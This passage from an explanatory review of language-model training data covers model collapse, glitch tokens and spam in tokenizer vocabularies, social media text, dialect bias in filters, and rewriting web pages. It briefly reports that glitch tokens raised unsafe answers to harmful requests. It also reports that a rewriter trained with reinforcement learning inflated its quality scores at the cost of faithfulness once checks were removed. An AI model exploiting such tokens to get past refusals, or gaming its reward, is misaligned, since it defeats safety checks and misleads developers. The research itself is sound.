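Real models also tend to favour likely wording and common subjects, which speeds up the loss. Developers often strengthen this tendency when they generate text. *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (2026), a study of radiology reports, sampled each token from at most the 50 most likely, with a setting that further favoured the likeliest of these. If the disease appears a fifth less often in each model's output than in its training set, the expected number falls from 5 to 4, then to 3.2, and to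 about 0.5 after ten rounds.

### Adding text instead of replacing it

Developers can keep their old data when they add machine-written text. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, kept the original human text and added each model generation's output to it. According to *Context Collapse* (2026), they proved that the drift from the original data stays within a limit, and supported this with experiments on transformers (the design behind most language models) and two other kinds of generative model.

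In the example, the 5 original texts about the disease would stay in the training set no matter how many machine-written texts were added. If the models had no bias against the topic, chance would typically change its share by less than 2 texts per 1,000, even after an unlimited number of rounds. The table shows the expected result after ten rounds if each model instead writes about the topic a fifth less often.

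| What each new model trains on | Texts about the disease per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Only the previous model's text | 0.5 |
| 10% new human text and 90% from the previous model | 1.9 |
| All earlier text plus 1,000 new machine-written texts | 3.3 |
| 50% new human text and 50% from the previous model | 4.2 |

Keeping old text prevents most of the loss, but the loss continues if the models are biased, because machine-written texts slowly outnumber the human ones. *From Collapse to Improvement* (2026) gives a mathematical argument that retraining can't improve a model without a continual supply of real data. According to *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026), small fixed proportions of human text are not enough to prevent collapse, and the amount needed is larger than earlier work implied.

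*Context Collapse* describes a more pessimistic theoretical result, a proof by Dohmatob and colleagues that as little as 0.1% synthetic text can stop a model from improving as it gets more data. If this applied to all synthetic text, current training methods would hardly work. About 40% of the training text for Microsoft's Phi-4 was synthetic, as Tramel notes, and the model outperformed OpenAI's GPT-4o on tests of science and mathematics. Its developers generated that text deliberately rather than collecting what earlier models had left on the web. Tramel works on synthetic data at Nvidia and has a professional interest in its success, but Phi-4 is still a clear counterexample to the idea that a large share of synthetic text always ruins a model.

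Many of the proofs on both sides concern systems much simpler than language models. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) lists results showing that mixing clean and synthetic data reduces collapse in linear models, Gaussian distributions and several other standard statistical methods. These results explain the mechanism well, but a developer can't use them to determine what percentage of machine-written posts is safe.

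Minchev, Alexandrov and colleagues test model collapse more directly in *Toward Evaluating Model Collapse in LLMs*. They built a program that repeats the cycle of selecting text, training a model and generating new text, and used it for what they describe as the first realistic evaluation of collapse in continual pre-training. Accuracy fell consistently from one round to the next when the share of synthetic text was high. Selecting the synthetic text more carefully, as a developer would in practice, reduced the decline but did not prevent it.

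The web as a whole is closer to the case where machine-written text is added to human text than to the case where it replaces it. Pages from before 2022 are still in the archives, people continue to write, and they choose or edit much of the machine-written text they publish. The risk is greater for a company that regularly updates a model on recent posts alone, because its training data contains less old human text and, on a platform such as LinkedIn, a large share of new machine-written text.

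A developer who has kept the original human text can recover from model collapse by training a new model on it. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes recovery as nearly impossible, which may be true of a model that can train only on its own output. Recording when each page was first collected takes little effort and helps identify human text, because a page from before ChatGPT's release is very unlikely to be machine-written. For newer text, developers can use detectors to give suspect pages less weight in training, or look for watermarks, which are statistical patterns that some models add to their output.

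## Spam and usernames in a model's vocabulary

Removing spam from a training set can still leave traces of it in the model. A model's vocabulary is the fixed list of tokens it can use, which the developer chooses before training starts. If the developer builds this list from rougher text than the model later trains on, the vocabulary can include usernames and spam phrases that rarely appear in the training data.

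### How a tokenizer builds its vocabulary

A tokenizer splits text into tokens. Most tokenizers build their vocabularies by byte-pair encoding (BPE), which starts with single bytes, each usually one character in English. It then repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring tokens within words into a new token, until the vocabulary reaches the size the developer wants.

Suppose a tiny collection of text contains "tea" seven times, "ten" three times, "ox" once and the username "zox" five times. The first four merges are:

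| Merge | Most frequent pair | Occurrences | New token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | t + e | 10 | te |
| 2 | te + a | 7 | tea |
| 3 | o + x | 6 | ox |
| 4 | z + ox | 5 | zox |

If the developer stops here, the username has its own token, while the word "ten" still takes two (te and n).

If a quality filter removes the five comments that contain "zox", the tokenizer still turns the name into a single token, but the model never trains on it. For every token, a model stores a list of numbers called an embedding, which is the only information it receives about that token in a prompt. These numbers start out random, and without training they carry no information about how "zox" is spelled or what it refers to. Researchers call such tokens under-trained, or "glitch tokens" when they cause strange output. An invented name with no token of its own causes less trouble, because the tokenizer splits it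 into shorter pieces that the model has trained on as parts of other words.

### SolidGoldMagikarp

In *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) describe finding such tokens by accident while grouping the embeddings of GPT-2 and a similar model, GPT-J, by similarity. The same odd strings, including "SolidGoldMagikarp", "TheNitromeFan" and "RandomRedditorWithNo", kept turning up near the centres of unrelated groups.

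When the researchers asked ChatGPT to repeat these strings, it returned "distribute" for the first and "182" for the second. An older GPT-3 model returned "You're a jerk" when asked to repeat "StreamerBot". For other tokens, it either output a statement that it hadn't heard the question or spelled out unrelated words.

Rumbelow and Watkins then tested all 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary that GPT-2 and GPT-3 share, and 374 caused problems. Of these, 241 caused only minor errors and were often fragments of common words. For example, ChatGPT repeated "bsite" as "website". The researchers classed the other 133 as "truly weird".

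A follow-up, *SolidGoldMagikarp II* (2023), tested three models by showing them examples of a string being repeated, then giving them a new string to repeat. GPT-J repeated only 17 of 85 anomalous tokens, but all 100 ordinary words and all 100 random strings of letters and digits. It could therefore repeat unfamiliar strings, but usually failed when the whole string was a single token that it had barely learned.

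Commenters on the post *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* traced several of the names to leading members of r/counting, a Reddit community where people count upwards one comment at a time. Simon Willison, a software developer and blogger, links another token, "davidjl", to a member with 163,477 posts there. GPT-4 misread the token as "jndl" or "jspb". Other tokens came from online shops and computer games, and one was the name of a bot that reposted a streamer's messages on Reddit.

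The most likely explanation is that the text used to build the tokenizer included these Reddit comments but the models' training text mostly did not. GPT-2 trained on pages that Reddit users had linked to, which would rarely include the usernames of the people counting. *Glitch token catalog almost a full clear* supports this by counting how often each token appears in an open copy of GPT-2's training text, where most of the known glitch tokens were rare.

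### Finding under-trained tokens from a model's weights

Asking a model to repeat every token is slow, and a failure doesn't show whether the token was rare in training. In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) developed a way to find tokens that were probably rare in training by examining the model's weights before prompting it.

Many models have separate embeddings for reading tokens and for predicting them. If a token never appears in the training text, its input embedding usually stays small or shrinks towards zero, because weight decay keeps reducing it and no other update increases it. Land and Bartolo therefore look for unusually small input embeddings.

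Other models use the same embeddings for both purposes, so this test doesn't work. At every training step, the model learns to give lower scores to tokens that didn't come next. A token that never comes next gets only these downward adjustments, so all unused tokens end up pointing in a similar direction. Land and Bartolo average the embeddings of some tokens known to be unused, such as reserved placeholders, and call the result *u*. They then measure how far each token's embedding E(i) is from that direction:

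distance(i) = 1 − (E(i) · u) / (|E(i)| × |u|)

The distance is 0 if the two vectors point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles. The researchers take the most suspicious 2% of tokens and prompt the model to repeat each one. They count a token as under-trained if the model always gives it a probability below 1%.

They checked the method on OLMo, an open model whose developers could supply counts of every token in its training text. The measurements from the weights closely tracked these counts, even for common tokens. Prompting OLMo with every token found 191 failures, and prompting it with only the top 2% found 175.

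| Model | Vocabulary size | Confirmed under-trained tokens | Share of vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 50,257 | 67 | 0.13% |
| GPT-J 6B | 50,400 | 200 | 0.40% |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 50,277 | 10 | 0.02% |
| OLMo v1.7 7B | 50,280 | 178 | 0.35% |
| Llama 2 70B | 32,000 | 32 | 0.10% |
| Llama 3 8B | 128,256 | 556 | 0.43% |
| Gemma 7B | 256,000 | 800 | 0.31% |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 151,646 | 2,450 | 1.62% |

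The true number for Qwen1.5 is probably higher. The researchers tested only 2,966 of its tokens, and more than 80% of those failed.

GPT-NeoX and OLMo use the same tokenizer, which EleutherAI built from The Pile. GPT-NeoX also trained on The Pile and has 10 confirmed under-trained tokens, while OLMo trained on different text and has 178. Similarly, GPT-J reused GPT-2's tokenizer but trained on different text, and it has three times as many under-trained tokens as GPT-2 XL. "SolidGoldMagikarp" failed the test for under-trained tokens in GPT-J but not in GPT-2.

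Not all of these tokens come from junk. Some are leftover pieces of longer tokens, like "ox" in the example, and others are characters from rare scripts. A single file can also create a token if it repeats a string often enough. Land and Bartolo traced several long tokens in StarCoder2, a model for writing code, to one document that repeated a very long variable name. *From Where Words Come* (2026) found that variable names and their parts made up 44% of the under-trained tokens in a smaller StarCoder2 model. It proposes limiting the influence of large code repositories when building a vocabulary. The same approach should help with a forum where a few people post hundreds of thousands of times.

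### Gambling and pornography phrases in GPT-4o

OpenAI gave GPT-4o a new, larger vocabulary in May 2024. MIT Technology Review reported in *GPT-4o's Chinese token-training data is polluted by spam and porn websites* that only three of the vocabulary's 100 longest Chinese tokens were common enough for everyday conversation. The rest were phrases used in gambling or pornography.

Written Chinese has no spaces between words, so BPE can merge a whole phrase into one token. Spam pages repeat the same phrases exactly, while ordinary writers vary theirs, which helps explain why spam dominates the longest tokens. The shortage of open Chinese text may also make spam a larger share of what a crawler collects.

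Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens*, examined all of GPT-4o's tokens with more than two Chinese characters. A team of 12 native speakers, six of them with doctorates, classified 773 (46.6%) as polluted, including 459 about gambling and 219 that were sexual. The researchers then trained a model on these labels and used it, along with search results for each token, to classify the vocabularies of other models.

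| Vocabulary | Polluted tokens | Share of long Chinese tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, o1, o3, GPT-4.5, GPT-4.1 | 773 | 46.6% |
| BLOOM | 118 | 1.7% |
| Qwen2, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 | 48 | 1.0% |
| GLM4 | 19 | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3, R1 | 17 | 0.2% |
| Llama 3 | 6 | 5.8% |
| Gemma 1, Gemma 2 | 1 | 0.1% |
| GPT-3.5, GPT-4 | 0 | 0% |

The definition of pollution covers anything "undesirable, uncommon, or useless". DeepSeek's 17 polluted tokens include the Chinese for "sexual disease" and "play games", which are ordinary phrases, so the smaller counts are weak evidence of spam. GPT-4o's count is much larger, and about 88% of it is gambling or sexual content. The Chinese companies' much lower shares suggest this was avoidable.

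Zhang and colleagues measured the effect on answers by asking models to explain and repeat polluted and normal Chinese tokens. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Explain, normal | Explain, polluted | Repeat, normal | Repeat, polluted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.1 | 72.2 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| GPT-4o | 88.0 | 43.7 | 96.0 | 54.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 90.2 | 46.2 | 96.7 | 51.7 |
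| o4-mini | 91.4 | 39.7 | 92.6 | 36.8 |

GPT-4 Turbo is a good control because it uses the older vocabulary, which splits these phrases into shorter tokens. It repeated every phrase correctly, so the phrases are not too strange for a model to copy. The newer models fail because their tokenizer turns each phrase into a single token that they have not learned well.

### Estimating secret training data from a vocabulary

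BPE merges frequent pairs first, so a token's number in the vocabulary is a rough guide to how common it was in the tokenizer's text. Zhang and colleagues used open datasets to fit a formula for this relationship:

F(i) = e^a × i^b

F is the frequency of the token numbered *i*, and *a* and *b* are fitted constants, with *b* negative. They tested the method on mC4, a multilingual version of C4, and estimated that 3.1% of its Chinese text was polluted, compared with a measured share of 2.1%. Spam also appears outside spam sites. One news page in mC4 was mostly normal but had the name of a lottery game 67 times at the top and bottom.

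The researchers then applied the formula to GPT-4o, using the token for the name of a Japanese pornographic actress. The token's position in the vocabulary, number 185,946, implied that pages related to her made up about 0.5% of the Chinese text. To check this, they added such pages to The Pile at 0.5% and built a new vocabulary, in which her name was number 181,497. Noticeably larger or smaller shares gave clearly different positions. But The Pile is mostly English, so the check tested a 0.5% share of all the text rather than of the Chinese text.

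The paper's most striking claim is that her name appears about 2.6 times as often as a polite Chinese word for "hello". This doesn't follow from the formula, because the word for "hello" is number 188,633 in the vocabulary, so close to the name that the two should be about equally frequent. Nearly all of the difference arises because the calculation also multiplies frequency by length, and the name has five characters while the greeting has two.

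These estimates also describe the text used to build the vocabulary, which may contain much more spam than the text used to train the model. If OpenAI removed most of the spam after building the vocabulary but before training the model, that would explain both the spam tokens and GPT-4o's failures on them. Zhang and colleagues suggest instead that the spam stayed in pre-training and was missing only from later stages. GPT-4o explained 44% of the polluted tokens correctly, so it must have learned something about them, though some are harmless phrases such as "watch online". *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data* concludes that GPT-5 was trained on phrases from adult websites. This conclusion rests partly on the size of embeddings in gpt-oss, but a commenter points out that many factors can affect embedding size.

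In *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, Miyashita (2026) looked for traces of training data in the weights that models use to score possible next tokens. Miyashita used singular value decomposition, a standard mathematical method, to find the main directions in these weights, then listed the tokens most strongly linked to each. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, both before and after post-training, some directions were linked to words that Miyashita considered unfit to print. The paper withholds the words, so readers can't judge how bad they are.

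In Gemma 2 2B, the tightest group was words in old English spelling, which Miyashita attributes to the many digitised historical documents. However, Land and Bartolo had found words with the same archaic letter among the under-trained tokens of earlier Gemma models. Under-trained tokens tend to point in the same direction, so a tight group could also mean that these words were rare in the training data.

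### Models released in 2026

Language models still have under-trained tokens. In *GlitchPatch*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to repeat every token in their vocabularies, spell it and count its characters. Qwen3.8 27B failed at least one task for 11.9% of its tokens, GLM-4.7-Flash for 13.2% and Gemma 4 31B for 13.8%. These figures are far higher than Land and Bartolo's because the test is much harder to pass. A model may understand a word and still miscount its letters.

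Some of the failures affect ordinary work. In one example, a model asked about "fortawesome", the name of an icon library, gave an answer about a fort-building game. Tang and colleagues sampled 2,000 failing tokens from each of five models and gave the models practical tasks that included them, such as copying text exactly or completing names in code. The models were right 45% of the time.

The researchers also developed a repair that doesn't change the model. Before a problem token reaches the model, their program replaces it with shorter tokens that spell the same text. This fixed 85% of the failing tokens on average and raised accuracy on the practical tasks to 68%. It also cut the share of unsafe answers to harmful requests containing such tokens from 23% to 6%, so the fault can be a safety risk if someone exploits it.

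The evidence on spam phrases is less current. OpenAI was still using an extended version of GPT-4o's vocabulary for gpt-oss in August 2025, according to its *gpt-oss* documentation, and Zhang and colleagues report that GPT-5 has the same polluted tokens. Tang and colleagues did not count spam phrases in the 2026 vocabularies. They cite user reports as evidence that glitch tokens persist in GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5, but the Opus report, *Opus 5 Glitch Text*, describes odd replies to ordinary words rather than to glitch tokens. The words are "see the below" followed by a dash, which the model seems to treat as the start of a text to continue.

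For most users, this is a minor fault. Severely under-trained tokens usually make up between 0.1% and 1% of a vocabulary, and few people ever type strings such as a lottery slogan or an obscure Reddit username. The fault is also easy to prevent. Land and Bartolo advise developers to build the tokenizer from text that represents the model's training data, then check for under-trained tokens after a small test run. Correcting the vocabulary after full training is much harder, because the model's embeddings are tied to it.

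## Where social media text improves a model

A vocabulary built from informal text can also help a model, provided the model trains on such text too, because it gives slang, hashtags and emojis their own tokens. *SMILE* (Bashlovkina, Matthews and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a tweet that ends with a laughing emoji. Its writer saw a man crying, assumed a relative had died, then learned the truth and wanted to burst out. A model whose standard tokenizer had no token for the emoji labelled the tweet as sad. A model with a tokenizer and training text drawn mostly from social media correctly labelled it as joyful.

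### What posts contain that edited text lacks

Posts contain dialogue, slang, dialect, personal questions and remarks about things that happened that day. To measure the difference in vocabulary, Bashlovkina and colleagues compared English posts from Twitter and Reddit with web pages from the same five months of 2020, using

divergence = Σ (p(i) − q(i)) × ln(p(i) / q(i))

Here p(i) and q(i) are the shares of token *i* in the two collections. The result is 0 if the shares are identical, and a common rule of thumb treats anything above 0.25 as a large difference. Posts and web pages differed by more than 2.8 in every month. From one month to the next, the vocabulary of posts also changed about twice as much as that of web pages.

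Pre-training text goes out of date, and fine-tuning doesn't fully make up for it. Longpre and colleagues trained models on versions of C4 from 2013, 2016, 2019 and 2022, then fine-tuned and tested them on news, tweets and scientific papers from different years. The 1.5-billion-parameter models' scores fell by about 0.4 points on average for each year between the pre-training text and the test, even when the fine-tuning examples came from the same year as the test. Models trained on newer text also did worse on older tests. Recent posts can help keep a model current, but so can recent news articles, and scores fell more per year on the news tasks than on the Twitter ones.

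Longpre and colleagues count dialogue, forums and social media as half of the training text for LaMDA, a Google model built for conversation. As with PaLM, this share doesn't show how much the conversations contributed to the model's performance.

### Mixing posts with web pages

SMILE provides the comparison that those large models lack. Bashlovkina and colleagues collected 6 billion posts from Twitter, Reddit, Facebook and Telegram. They trained 220-million-parameter models from scratch on different mixtures of these posts and C4, with the same training budget for each model. Models that used both kinds of text trained on C4 first and the posts last, and each tokenizer matched its model's mixture. They then fine-tuned every model separately on 11 tasks.

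The table shows scores out of 100 by the share of social media text.

| Task | 0% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion in tweets (4 categories) | 75.7 | 83.0 | 83.3 | 83.5 | 83.8 |
| Emotion in Reddit posts (27 categories) | 50.9 | 52.3 | 52.4 | 55.6 | 52.3 |
| Irony in tweets | 70.0 | 78.5 | 80.0 | 78.7 | 78.3 |
| Stance on an issue in tweets | 68.0 | 74.2 | 73.3 | 73.2 | 71.9 |
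| Positive or negative Yelp reviews | 97.4 | 97.6 | 97.6 | 97.6 | 97.7 |
| Summarising Reddit posts as titles | 28.8 | 29.5 | 29.0 | 29.0 | 28.5 |
| Average of all 11 tasks | 62.4 | 66.3 | 66.6 | 66.6 | 66.1 |

Making social media posts 20% of the training text brought more than nine-tenths of the best average gain. Raising the share further made little difference. Training on posts alone gave the best results for recognizing emotion in tweets, but it beat the 80% mixture by only 0.3 points, about as much as scores varied when the researchers repeated the fine-tuning. The 80% mixture had the highest average only because of its unusually good result on emotion in Reddit posts. Without that task, the 50% mixture would be ahead.

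Summarising Reddit posts worked best when the training data was mostly C4, which is odd because the posts are social media text, but the differences are all under one point. C4 may also have contained some of the answers. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) audited C4 in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* and found that it contained about a quarter of the short summaries in this dataset's test set, word for word. Bashlovkina and colleagues used only posts from 2022 to keep test material out of their social media text, but this precaution didn't cover C4, which dates from 2019.

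Part of the overall gain came from the tokenizer. Replacing only the tokenizer with one built from posts raised the average score by 1.8 points, replacing only the training text raised it by 2.8, and replacing both raised it by 3.7. On emotion in tweets, the new tokenizer alone raised the score by 6.1 points. The standard tokenizer split "worry" into three fragments when it followed a hash sign.

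T5 XXL, a much larger model with 11 billion parameters, averaged 66.8 without the posts, almost the same as the best small model. It trained for longer and only on C4. Social media text therefore made up for a fiftyfold difference in size on these tasks, which is valuable to a company that must classify millions of comments cheaply. The result is weaker evidence that a frontier model needs more posts, and Bashlovkina and colleagues ask whether the benefit disappears at some size.

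### Earlier models trained on tweets and reviews

The idea goes back to BERT, a model Google released in 2018 for classifying and labelling text. In *Cost-effective Selection of Pretraining Data*, Dai, Karimi and colleagues (2020) continued BERT's training on either 0.9 billion tokens of tweets or 0.6 billion tokens of Yelp reviews. They compared the resulting models with the original BERT and with versions that other groups had trained on scientific or clinical text.

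One of the two new models scored highest on six of the eight tasks with social media text, beating the original BERT by 0.7 to 1.8 points. Neither improved on the original on the four tasks with scientific or clinical text. BioBERT, which had trained further on 18 billion tokens of biology articles, did worse than the original on seven of the eight social media tasks. Most quality filters would presumably rate journal articles far above tweets, even though further training on articles lowered scores on most of these tasks.

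The training text doesn't have to match the task's text exactly. The model trained on Yelp reviews beat the one trained on tweets on all three tweet classification tasks. Dai and colleagues suspected that tweets are too short to teach a model much about context, which could also explain why Llama had trouble with long texts after training on short posts.

BERTweet, another model from 2020, was trained only on tweets. It averaged 67.9 on SMILE's seven Twitter tasks, compared with 62.3 for the model trained on C4 and 68.0 for the one trained on the best mixture. Both of those models have twice as many parameters as BERTweet.

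### The joke forum that topped an instruction set

Ruozhiba is a Chinese forum for puns and questions with a logical trap, in the style of "Why didn't my parents invite me to their wedding?" It became well known among developers through *COIG-CQIA*, an instruction-tuning dataset that Liang, Bai and colleagues (2024) built from 18 Chinese sources. They trained Qwen2 7B on each source separately, then had GPT-4o grade each resulting model's answers to about 200 varied requests.

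| Source | Examples | Who wrote the answers | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction tuning | 0 | – | 53.7 |
| Ruozhiba | 240 | GPT-4 | 83.5 |
| Zhihu (general questions) | 8,837 | Users | 63.7 |
| SegmentFault (programming questions) | 458 | Users | 58.6 |
| Douban (books and films) | 3,132 | Users | 47.0 |
| Xiaohongshu (daily life and shopping) | 1,508 | Users | 36.9 |
| WikiHow (instructions) | 1,876 | The site's contributors | 30.2 |
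| All 18 sources | 45,173 | Various | 68.7 |

A model trained on the 240 Ruozhiba examples outperformed one trained on the whole collection. Liang and colleagues attribute this to the jokes and traps in the examples, which they think teach a model to reason carefully.

The forum supplied only the questions, however. The researchers took the titles of the 500 threads with the most upvotes and discarded those that were toxic or unanswerable. People then identified the trap in each remaining question and prompted GPT-4 until its answer was correct. Qwen2 learned from 240 carefully checked GPT-4 answers, and a model from the same family graded the results. Any set of questions with answers like these might have worked as well. The comparison doesn't test this, because it doesn't include a set of 240 ordinary questions that GPT-4 answered in the same way.

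Zhihu is better evidence for text that users wrote themselves. Its answers raised the average score by 10 points, after severe selection. Liang and colleagues started with 10 million answers, required at least 50 upvotes, removed sensitive content, had GPT-4 score the rest and finished with a human review, which left fewer than one in a thousand. Scores for writing text rose from 54.3 to 91.9, but scores for answering questions about a given passage fell from 58.7 to 36.1.

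Posts from Douban and Xiaohongshu also went through filters and human review, but training on them made Qwen2 worse. Film reviews and holiday posts aren't written as replies, so the researchers had to invent a request to go with each one. WikiHow articles gave even worse results, so the problem isn't that the posts came from social media. Liang and colleagues attribute the WikiHow result to the narrow range of requests, nearly all of which are how-to questions.

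### Whose writing the filters discard

A filter that removes informal text also removes more of the writing of some groups of people than of others. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan, Card and colleagues rebuilt GPT-3's quality filter from its published description. The filter separates text resembling Wikipedia, books and pages popular on Reddit from ordinary web pages. The researchers used it to score 910,000 articles from the student newspapers of 1,410 American high schools.

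Articles from larger schools in richer, more urban and better-educated areas scored higher. Each factor had a small effect when the researchers controlled for the others. A school's average score was one percentage point higher where local house prices were double, or where 17 more adults per hundred had degrees. But the effects add up. The fitted formula predicts a score about 12 points higher for a school in a fully urban county where 60% of adults have degrees and houses cost $800,000 than for one in a fully rural county where 20% have degrees and houses cost $100,000. The formula explains only 14% of the variation between schools, so a school's location is a poor guide to the score of a particular article.

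The filter scored news from unreliable outlets as high as news from reliable ones, so it wasn't measuring accuracy. In opinion pieces, words such as "I" and "you" lowered the score by five points, a penalty that would also lower the scores of the personal questions and replies that fill a forum.

C4's developers removed every page containing a word from a list of "bad" words. In an audit of the dataset, Dodge and colleagues used a classifier based on tweets from known locations to estimate what share of pages in each dialect this filter removed. The estimates were 42% for African American English, 32% for English associated with Hispanic speakers and 6% for English associated with white speakers. Most of the removed pages were not sexual, and some discussed medicine or law.

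*Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) examined newer datasets and filters that use models instead of word lists. Thirteen of 16 filters scored web pages in African American English lower than pages in the English associated with white Americans. The next table shows the share of documents that a classifier labelled as African American English.

| Dataset | Share of documents |
|---|---|
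| RedPajama-v2 (little filtering) | 0.18% |
| C4 without the word list | 0.11% |
| C4 | 0.07% |
| FineWeb | 0.03% |
| DCLM | 0.01% |
| FineWeb-Edu | 0.0009% |

FineWeb-Edu's share of African American English is about a thirtieth of FineWeb's, which helps explain why the model that Penedo and colleagues trained on FineWeb-Edu was much worse at predicting tweets in this dialect. The true shares are probably lower, because when speakers of the dialect checked a sample from C4, they found its features in fewer than half of the documents labelled as African American English. Many of the others were lists of search terms or rappers' names.

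People write on social media much as they talk, so it is an obvious place to find the missing text. Adding posts should therefore repair part of the loss, though neither Deas and colleagues nor Dodge and colleagues trained a model to test this. Posts can also misrepresent a dialect. The reviewers thought 51% of the C4 texts with features of African American English were unlikely to be by a native speaker. Some were adverts in which companies imitated the dialect.

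A developer may want a model that understands how people write without copying it. Deas and colleagues cite a study in which African American users preferred chatbots that did not write in African American English.

These drawbacks count more against very strict filters than against filtering itself. When Longpre and colleagues removed the lowest-rated 9% of C4, question answering improved by 2.5%, but removing 54% improved it by only 0.7%.

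### Variety, and the conditions for a gain

Longpre and colleagues also tested their models trained on incomplete versions of The Pile on 27 sets of questions. Removing Common Crawl lowered the average score by 4.8%, and removing books lowered it by 2.7%. Broad sources sometimes mattered more than specialised ones, even on specialised questions. Performance on academic questions fell by 5.9% without Common Crawl but rose by 2.2% without academic papers.

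Leaving out the small "social" part raised the average by 0.4%, although performance fell by 3.7% on questions about web pages and 3.5% on common-sense questions. Removing any of the nine sources lowered the scores on both kinds of question, so these declines don't show that chat logs and forum comments in particular teach common sense. Either variety in general helps, or the full model happened to do well on these questions. Longpre and colleagues recommend including as many sources as possible, which supports including some social media text but gives no reason to include a lot.

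SMILE gives a rough idea of how much a large share of social media text lowers scores on general language tests. On SuperGLUE, a set of such tests, the model trained only on C4 averaged 62.6, the model trained on 80% social media text averaged 62.7, and the model trained only on posts averaged 59.9. Keeping a fifth of the training text from C4 was enough to avoid the loss on SuperGLUE. On GLUE, an easier set, both models trained on posts scored about a point below the C4 model.

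Scores also depended on the platform. A model trained only on Reddit posts scored 62.4 on SuperGLUE, close to the C4 model's score, while one trained only on tweets scored 57.6.

These results are consistent with the decline that Xing and colleagues measured in Llama. SMILE's models also trained on posts last, but they then received many labelled examples of each task, and the tasks mostly involved recognising something in a short text. None required the models to reason through a science question or refuse a harmful request. The clearest gains came on tasks that use the same kind of language as the posts, and a fifth of the training text was enough for most of them. The 4chan experiment also worked best with a modest share, at 10%. In instruction tuning, where the model learns to imitate every example, posts helped only after people had picked out the best replies or GPT-4 had written new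 ones.

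## Rewriting low-quality pages before training

People could check every GPT-4 answer to the Ruozhiba questions because there were only 240. Developers of pre-training data use a similar method on billions of pages, which is too many to check by hand. A language model rewrites pages that a quality filter would discard, a filter scores the rewrites, and the developers add the best ones to the good text.

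*Mi:dm 2.0 Korea-centric Bilingual Language Models* (2026) describes a model whose developers rewrote some of the Korean web pages their filter had rejected. They ran the rewrites through the same filter and trained only on those that passed. Many developers also rewrite good pages to get several versions of the same facts. For Trinity Large, the data company DatologyAI generated about 6.5 trillion tokens of rephrased web text, according to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*.

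### One page, step by step

*RePro* (Yu and Xiong, 2026) gives the example of a web page with a job interview question about shifting the hexadecimal number 0xFF right by 2 bits. One user replied, "i THINK since FF is 1111 1111", and worked out the answer, 0x3F. The rest of the page is mostly invitations to sign in and comment.

The DCLM classifier ranked this page above only 4.8% of the pages in the pool. The standard DCLM dataset keeps about the top 10%, so the page would normally be discarded. Yu and Xiong's rewriting model received the page with instructions to delete menus, adverts and footers, keep everything meaningful and add nothing. The model deleted the invitations to sign in and turned the reply into three full sentences that explain the shift in binary.

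The classifier ranked the new version above 97.9% of pages. Finally, the researchers keep the highest-scoring rewrites, up to the same number of tokens as the good original text.

The rewritten answer is correct and easier to follow, but it drops the user's "i THINK". If the answer had been wrong, this could have made the mistake sound more confident. The classifier probably wouldn't have caught it, because it looks only at words and pairs of words.

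### How much the rewriter may change

The simplest way to rewrite a page is to paraphrase it. For its *Nemotron-CC* dataset, Nvidia used Mistral NeMo, a 12-billion-parameter model, to paraphrase low-quality pages in the style of Wikipedia (Su, Kong and colleagues, 2024). The model worked on passages of at most 512 tokens because it tended to oversimplify longer ones. It turned 403 billion tokens of low-quality text into 336 billion, and it used good pages to write another 1.5 trillion tokens of summaries, lists, paraphrases, and questions with answers.

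Nemotron-CC contains 4.4 trillion distinct tokens of original text, compared with 1.0 trillion in DCLM and 0.2 trillion in FineWeb-Edu. The difference comes from how Su and colleagues selected pages, not from rewriting. They scored each page with three classifiers and used the highest score, stopped applying fixed rules to good pages, and kept pages of medium quality.

ReWire gives the rewriter much more freedom. In *Recycling the Web*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2025) had Meta's Llama 3.3 70B treat each page as an AI assistant's draft response to some task. They prompted Llama to work out the task, plan like an expert and write an improved version at least as long as the original. They generated about 400 billion tokens and kept the top 10% of the rewrites. About 82% of the selected rewrites came from pages whose original version was not good enough to keep. However, every page had already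 passed the RefinedWeb rules and deduplication, so these were not the worst pages on the web.

Yu and Xiong trained a smaller rewriter to stay closer to the page. They started from models with 1 billion or 4 billion parameters and used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries several outputs and learns to favour those that earn a higher reward. The reward for a rewrite is

r = 3 × (Q(rewrite) − Q(page)) + M + F + L

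Q is a quality score from 1 to 5 that a small rating model called DataMan assigns. M is 1 if the rewrite is close enough in meaning to the page, F is 1 if it has the same format, and L is 1 if it is no more than 1.25 times as long. Otherwise, each of these three is 0. The rewriter produces eight versions of every page, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely.

Under this formula, one extra point of quality counts as much as passing all three faithfulness checks. The rewriter could have raised its quality score by inventing text, but its average scores for meaning and format also rose during training. When Yu and Xiong removed the three checks, quality rose quickly and faithfulness collapsed.

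ReScraper is a 0.6-billion-parameter model that Yu and colleagues trained to imitate three others: one that extracts a page's main text, one that marks it to be kept, edited or deleted, and the 1-billion-parameter RePro rewriter. The training examples include a rewrite only where the second model marked a page for deletion but the FineWeb-Edu classifier gave the page at least 1 out of 5 for educational value. For all other pages, ReScraper lists the lines and phrases to remove, so it cannot add a false statement to them, though it can still remove something that a reader needs.

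### Rewrites compared with repeated good text

Since the first few repeats of good text are nearly as valuable as new text, a rewrite is useful only if it helps a model more than a second or third pass over a good page. To test this, Nguyen and colleagues trained some models on good text alone and others on good text plus an equal amount of rewrites, for the same total number of tokens. They also trained models on good text selected from twice as many pages. The table shows average scores on 22 tests, on the same 0 to 1 scale that Yu and colleagues used.

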